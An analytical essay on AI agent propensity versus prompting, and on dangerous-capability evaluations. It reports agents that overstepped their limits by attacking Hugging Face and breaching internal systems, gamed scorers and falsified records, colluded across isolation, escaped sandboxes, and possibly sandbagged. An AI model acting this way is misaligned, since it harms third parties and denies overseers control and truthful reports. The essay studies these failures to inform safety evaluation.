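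Users report similar trouble in everyday work. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. The most common label is "overeagerness", applied to 43% of the complaints, while only 6% are labelled as cheating on a reward. About four fifths describe minor harm or none, and 3.4% describe severe harm. A language model sorted the complaints, and nobody verified them. The collection doesn't count tasks that went well, so it shows what kinds of things go wrong but not how often.

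### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, exercises in which an agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a flag as proof. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this.

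The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The researchers examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

The prompts told each agent to break into its target using one specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. But ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, an accident of how they built the exercises. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

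Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit the flags right away because they believed an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have received full marks immediately. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the scorer they imagined, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how it worked.

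The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help one another. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. At least one agent refused, and readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quote its reasoning, in which it identified the activity as malicious.

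Defenders of the control premise can reasonably reply that every agent was prompted to hack something, and that the impossible tasks left it no honest way to succeed. No agent set out to attack a company for reasons of its own. OpenAI might have prevented the episode with solvable tasks and better isolation.

But the prompt had also restricted the means, and the agents treated that restriction as an obstacle. Some even strayed from the goal, running experiments that risked failing their own task so that other agents could learn about the scorer. Many of these agents had little to lose, because they had little budget left or thought that seeing the flag had already disqualified them, but helping other agents cheat still did not help them pass their own test.

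OpenAI was not in firm control either. Days earlier, it had paused some tests because agents had gained unauthorised access to the internal system they would later use to communicate. It replaced the system with a fresh copy and restarted the tests. Within about a day, agents were exchanging messages through it again.

The evidence has gaps. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, and the questions it and METR agreed on did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not run the unreleased model responsible for about 95% of the activity. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, although it had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

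### Prompts that no person wrote

In a simple chat, the user writes nearly all of the prompt. As an agent works, its prompt grows to include web pages, error messages, its own notes and messages from other agents. If most of the prompt came from sources like these, a model could follow it perfectly and still not be under anyone's control.

In July, one agent handed out hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents may have taken such messages for instructions. A researcher told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they complied. If so, the agents that risked their own tasks were doing what a prompt asked, though another agent had written that prompt.

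*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of influence in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the prompt said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

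The effect carried over to other problems. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent cheating, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

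In-context learning explains these results rather well. A teammate's cheat works like an example in the prompt, and the agents follow it much as a model follows swapped labels on film reviews. So the authors may be right about the mechanism, in which case it is also how bad behaviour spreads from one agent to another. The first 33% need a different explanation, because those agents had no cheat to copy. They may have inferred from the prompt that only the tests mattered, or they may already have had a tendency to cheat.

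### What training leaves behind

Developers train agents partly by rewarding good results. If an agent sometimes earns its reward by cheating and nobody notices, training strengthens the habit, and the agent may carry it into tasks whose prompts never mention cheating. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

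Bonial and colleagues' account allows for this. They count expectations from later training, such as instruction tuning, among a model's priors. A model might learn from its rewards to pass the test by any means. An innocent prompt could then lead it to cheat, and the person who wrote the prompt would have no way of knowing. The behaviour would still be context-directed extrapolation, but not the kind of user control that Bonial and colleagues had in mind.

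### Telling the two views apart

Neither view can be refuted when it is stated loosely. Those who say models do only what their prompts ask can always point to a prompt that set the goal, because a model does nothing without one, and their critics can always answer that harm requires only a goal and an ability, wherever the goal came from. Researchers can test the disagreement by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed.

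| What changes | If the prompt decides | If the model brings a tendency | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Similar rates of cheating | Very different rates | From 0.8% to 62.8% in Gray Swan's tests |
| The prompt, which now forbids cheating | Cheating stops | Cheating continues | A fall from 33.0% to 8.5% in Kouremetis's tests |
| The training | Little change on unrelated tasks | Cheating spreads to unrelated tasks | Anthropic's August 2026 result points to a tendency |
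| The goal, which is now trivial or already achieved | The agent stops | The agent starts projects of its own | None of these studies tested it |

Both the prompt and the training clearly matter. A few sentences in a prompt removed most of the cheating, which is hard to explain if models pursue aims of their own. But models also differed greatly, and some cheating continued after a prompt had forbidden it, which would be surprising if models did only what their prompts ask.

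The test in the last row would bear most directly on agency as the authors mean it. If an agent finished a harmless task, was free to stop, and instead began collecting passwords unrelated to its instructions or to any message it had received, that would refute the claim that prompts always set the goal. If agents reliably stopped, across many models and long runs, the claim would be much better supported than it is now.

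The same approach works for deception. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026), Stokel-Walker reported that agents in a British evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online. In the July incident, about 7% of the agents' records contained falsified output, though Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials. When the agents gave a reason for tampering with their records, it was always to fool the automatic scorer, never people. This fits the authors' view that models have no general aim to deceive. Researchers could check this by removing the scorer and seeing whether the falsification stops. But people rely on the same records, so they could be deceived even if no agent meant to do so.

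Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret because nobody has varied the conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents and study the most serious ones in depth, asking what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. These questions remain open for the July incident.

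### Ability and propensity

A model's propensity is what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests and is also one of the most capable models available. Its low rate is no evidence about whether it could break into a network if told to, and tests of hacking skill can't show whether a model will hack without being asked.

A model's tendency to cheat can also distort measurements of its ability. With the ordinary prompt, the models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The pass rate alone would have considerably overstated how good the models were at the intended tasks.

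The danger of unrequested behaviour depends on how often it happens and how capable the model is. AISI points out that cheating could do more harm as models improve even if it becomes no more common, because a more capable model may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect. Even a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred independent runs. The chance is probably lower in real use, because Gray Swan chose scenarios in which cheating was possible, but companies run agents far more than a hundred times.

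Even if in-context learning explains everything these models can do, a criminal can still supply a harmful goal. A well-meaning user may also ask for a passing score or more free disk space, and the model may deliver it in a way the user would have forbidden if they had thought of it. The theory gives no reason to expect either problem to be rare. It is mainly relevant to a model that forms a goal without prompting, and none of the incidents or experiments described here clearly shows a model doing that.

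## What tests for dangerous abilities can establish

Someone who wants to use a model to cause harm still needs one that is capable of helping. Lu and colleagues did not test models on hazardous tasks, but developers and public institutes have since done so, mostly in cybersecurity and biology.

### Results in cybersecurity

Testers often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden code. A harder test uses a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to explore, completing a chain of steps to reach its target.

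LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that, according to AISI, a preview version of Mythos was the first AI model to complete, without human help, a 32-step exercise in breaking into a corporate network. Its successor, Mythos 5, scored 78% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In June 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5 as far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as developing exploits, but only modestly ahead of the preview.

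Like Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 5 had no specific training in cybersecurity, and Anthropic attributes whatever skill it has there to general improvement.

Testing such models is itself risky. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests, which is safer but removes a tool that a real attacker would have.

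### Results in biology

Test results are harder to translate into risk in biology than in cybersecurity. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that a model can find and exploit a software weakness entirely on a computer, whereas biological harm requires someone to obtain materials and work in a laboratory. So evaluators mostly ask how much a model would help people who can do the physical work.

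Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new ones.

In September 2026, Anthropic used several kinds of test on Claude Mythos 5.1. Experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model and rated what they got. In a harmless exercise, five biologists with doctorates and a group of language-model specialists worked together for 16 hours on ways to resist engineered pathogens. Independent experts judged whether their ideas matched those of world-leading specialists. An automated test compared the model's work on RNA sequences with that of 57 people.

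Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model reached CB-1, and treated it as if it had. It concluded that the model did not reach CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. In June, Anthropic had been less sure of the same conclusion, calling it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

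*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably fell short of CB-2 but notes that the decision relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic also disclosed no independent check of this finding. The reviewers estimate that the human participants in the RNA test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability.

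The November results for Mythos 5.2 show how much interpreting these tests still depends on judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise with two scenarios, each with 16 participants. Thirteen participants in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not reach CB-2, but asks what score would have changed the decision. That seems fair, because a developer that sets no threshold score beforehand can interpret almost any modest improvement as falling short.

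### One model in two forms

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic reported that its new model, Mythos 5.2, was better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to break out of its test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, though Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before.

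Anthropic had made the same division in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. For cyber tasks that model was Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on them. Testing only Fable 5 would have shown how safe the product was but badly underestimated the underlying model's abilities.

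Anthropic's case for offering Fable to the public rests on safeguards. The company does not claim that the model lacks dangerous abilities, and it sells access to them under another name. The University of Bath's 2024 assurance relied instead on the claim that hazardous abilities had not emerged.

### What follows when testers can't bring an ability out

Evaluators can't rule out a catastrophic ability by testing the catastrophe itself, so they choose a kind of harm and find a safer task that shares some of its difficult steps. They get the best performance they can from the model on that task and use the result to estimate how it would do at the harmful one. Failure on the safer task is reassuring only if the harmful task is at least as hard and the evaluators got close to the model's best performance.

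How thoroughly testers need to search for a dangerous ability depends on whom they are worried about. If they are worried about a malicious user, they need to know whether that user could bring the ability out, so they can compare the user's resources with their own. A team of specialists with the developer's own training software can probably get more out of a model than a lone criminal can. If such a team fails to bring out the ability, the model may still have it, but it is probably out of that criminal's reach.

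It is harder to rule out that the model itself is holding back. It might avoid harmful subjects out of habit, or imitate a human approach when it has a better one. It might also deliberately do badly on a test to appear safe, which researchers call sandbagging.

One way to address underperformance is to prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not had the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators can use the same version for many tests, but they have to assume that they have thought of the main reasons the model might underperform and that helpful-only training has removed them. This assumption is plausible for a general reluctance to discuss weapons, because the reluctance would also appear during training and developers could correct it.

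The assumption is much weaker for a model that sandbags on only a few important tasks, since training might never include those tasks. Evaluators therefore need separate evidence against sandbagging, such as evidence that the model cannot work out how to sandbag or that its scores fit the trend from earlier models. The trend is weak evidence about abilities that tend to appear abruptly.

Anthropic reports that an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. The company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

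The other remedy is to fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, which Hofstätter and colleagues found more reliable than prompting on models with deliberately hidden abilities. Fine-tuning assumes instead that a model that holds back in the test also holds back on the training tasks, that the training penalises it for doing so, and that the penalty changes its behaviour.

Evaluators might train a model on 15 dangerous tasks and test it on five others. If the model holds back on only one of those five, the training would leave it unchanged. The evaluators could use training tasks that more closely resemble the test, but they might then teach the model a skill it did not have. Measuring how much information the model took from the training, as in *Bits That Count*, might help to distinguish a skill it already had from one it was taught. The distinction matters less if the worry is an attacker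 who can fine-tune the model, because that attacker could teach it the skill too.

Training can penalise underperformance only if somebody can recognise good performance. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a program can check whether the model has found the hidden code. In biology, graders may not recognise a plan better than any they could devise. Reinforcement learning also can't reward an approach the model never tries. So failure after fine-tuning is much stronger evidence of inability in hacking exercises than in the design of new weapons.

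### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and train further. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger of its two versions as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, through what they call malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

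The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one version on biology with a web browser and another on 264 hacking exercises with a browser and a command line. They kept the professional-level hacking exercises for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

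On one set of written questions about biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The zero therefore measured only the model's willingness to answer. But the fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though it had trained on data made for that purpose.

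OpenAI compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a model that it had already judged to be below the "High" level of risk. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average. The fine-tuned model scored 3 to 5 points higher on those tests than a version of DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model, that also had a browser.

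After the cybersecurity training, scores on the professional exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, succeeded on any of the five cyber ranges without hints. In most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw, the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that had little to do with hacking knowledge.

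They also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's successful solutions, and using a scaffold that made it choose among several next actions. Neither added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them at least once. Someone searching public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but needing so many would probably deter an intruder trying to remain unnoticed on a live system.

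According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High capability level in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the model would add little risk, and write that their results contributed to the decision to release it.

This was a fairly narrow conclusion about one model, two fields, an attacker with limited resources and the methods of mid-2025. It also depended on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. Much of it was relative to other models, since part of the reasoning was that people could already download a model about as good. Wallace and colleagues recognise that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release appearing to add much.

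Some of the study's weaknesses tend to exaggerate the danger. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated them and overstated how much of an advance gpt-oss was. The study could also have missed dangerous abilities, because the training sets were small, the scaffolds were simple, and nobody trained the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

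### After the weights are public

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can retest it when somebody publishes a better scaffold, and then add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once a model's parameters are public, nobody can recall them, so a test before release has to allow for methods that haven't been invented yet. No team of testers can find everything that outside researchers will discover over the following years.

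A better scaffold might fix poor time management and clumsy tool use. The failures of gpt-oss on the cyber ranges are therefore weaker evidence about what people can do with it in late 2026 than they were in August 2025, although the model itself has not changed. More generally, the limits that evaluators establish on hidden ability become less reliable as scaffolds improve.

Evaluators deal with this partly by leaving a safety margin. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help with weapons to need a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, so it released the model with those protections (*System card*, 2025). In the 2024 argument, by contrast, a lack of evidence for hazardous abilities was a reason for less caution.

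Anthropic also restricted some biology research on Mythos 5.1, although it concluded that the model was below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that developers make many decisions in this grey area, and proposes intermediate warning levels based on how far a model removes particular obstacles for an attacker. These would make it clearer in advance when a developer should act.

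Safety margins make a model less useful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* acknowledges that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because it still passed requests about subjects such as virology to a weaker model. The changes described there did let the model give healthcare professionals more help. A developer that understood the model's limits better could use a smaller margin.

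Evaluators also repeat their tests. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and regularly publishes a risk report on all its models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about misaligned models as a series of claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation it lists is that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", a possibility that Lu and colleagues thought they had largely ruled out.

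A model's failure on a test is also more informative if the testers publish how hard they tried to get it to succeed. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 could question the RNA test because they knew the model had two hours of tool use and a budget of one million tokens. They want Anthropic to show how the score changes with more computation. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the model has not reached its limit. Wallace and colleagues made a similar check on one biology test by asking many copies of gpt-oss the same question and taking the most common answer. More copies did not help, so that method had probably reached its limit.

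### What an argument from a mechanism would have to show

Lu and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues both reached reassuring conclusions, but by almost opposite methods:

| | Lu and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | General language, knowledge and reasoning | Biology and hacking, chosen to represent hazards |
| Help for the model in the main test | No examples and no instruction tuning | Refusals removed, further training on similar tasks, tools |
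| Models the conclusion covers | Any that hallucinate or need careful prompting, whatever their size | gpt-oss |
| Conclusion | No evidence of latent hazardous abilities | A small added risk from releasing this model |

Lu and colleagues had good reason to remove the examples, because they wanted to know what emerges without in-context learning. But someone testing for danger has to give the model every advantage that an attacker might give it. Their study had the weaker evidence about hazards but reached the much broader conclusion, and Tayyar Madabushi relied on that conclusion in advising governments.

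An argument from a mechanism could still be very valuable. Tests cover only existing models and the hazards somebody has thought of, while a good theory might cover others. Physics has many such arguments. For example, we know without testing that a 60-watt heater cannot melt a tonne of ice in an hour, because it gives off only 216 kilojoules in that time and melting even one kilogram takes about 334.

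In-context learning would support a similar conclusion about safety if researchers could identify the limits of what it can achieve. They would need to specify a hazardous task and explain why no prompt, tool or affordable fine-tuning would enable a particular model to complete it. Evaluators could then try to prove them wrong. Researchers would also need to identify which changes to the model would raise the limit, since a result about GPT-3 is of little use if reinforcement learning removes that limit.

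Training data is a promising place to look for such a limit. If models only extrapolate from what they have read, as Bonial and colleagues argue, removing a hazardous subject from the training text should weaken the related ability. Wallace and colleagues have some evidence on this from comparing gpt-oss and o4-mini, two OpenAI models with similar general abilities. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but after removing both models' refusals, they found that gpt-oss did about as well.

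This does not refute the extrapolation theory, because half of a very large amount of biology data may be enough. But it shows that a developer can't assume that less data means less ability. A better test would remove a subject almost entirely from the training data, have defenders of the theory predict how well the model could do in that subject, and give a team like Wallace's the time and money to try to get the model to do better than predicted.
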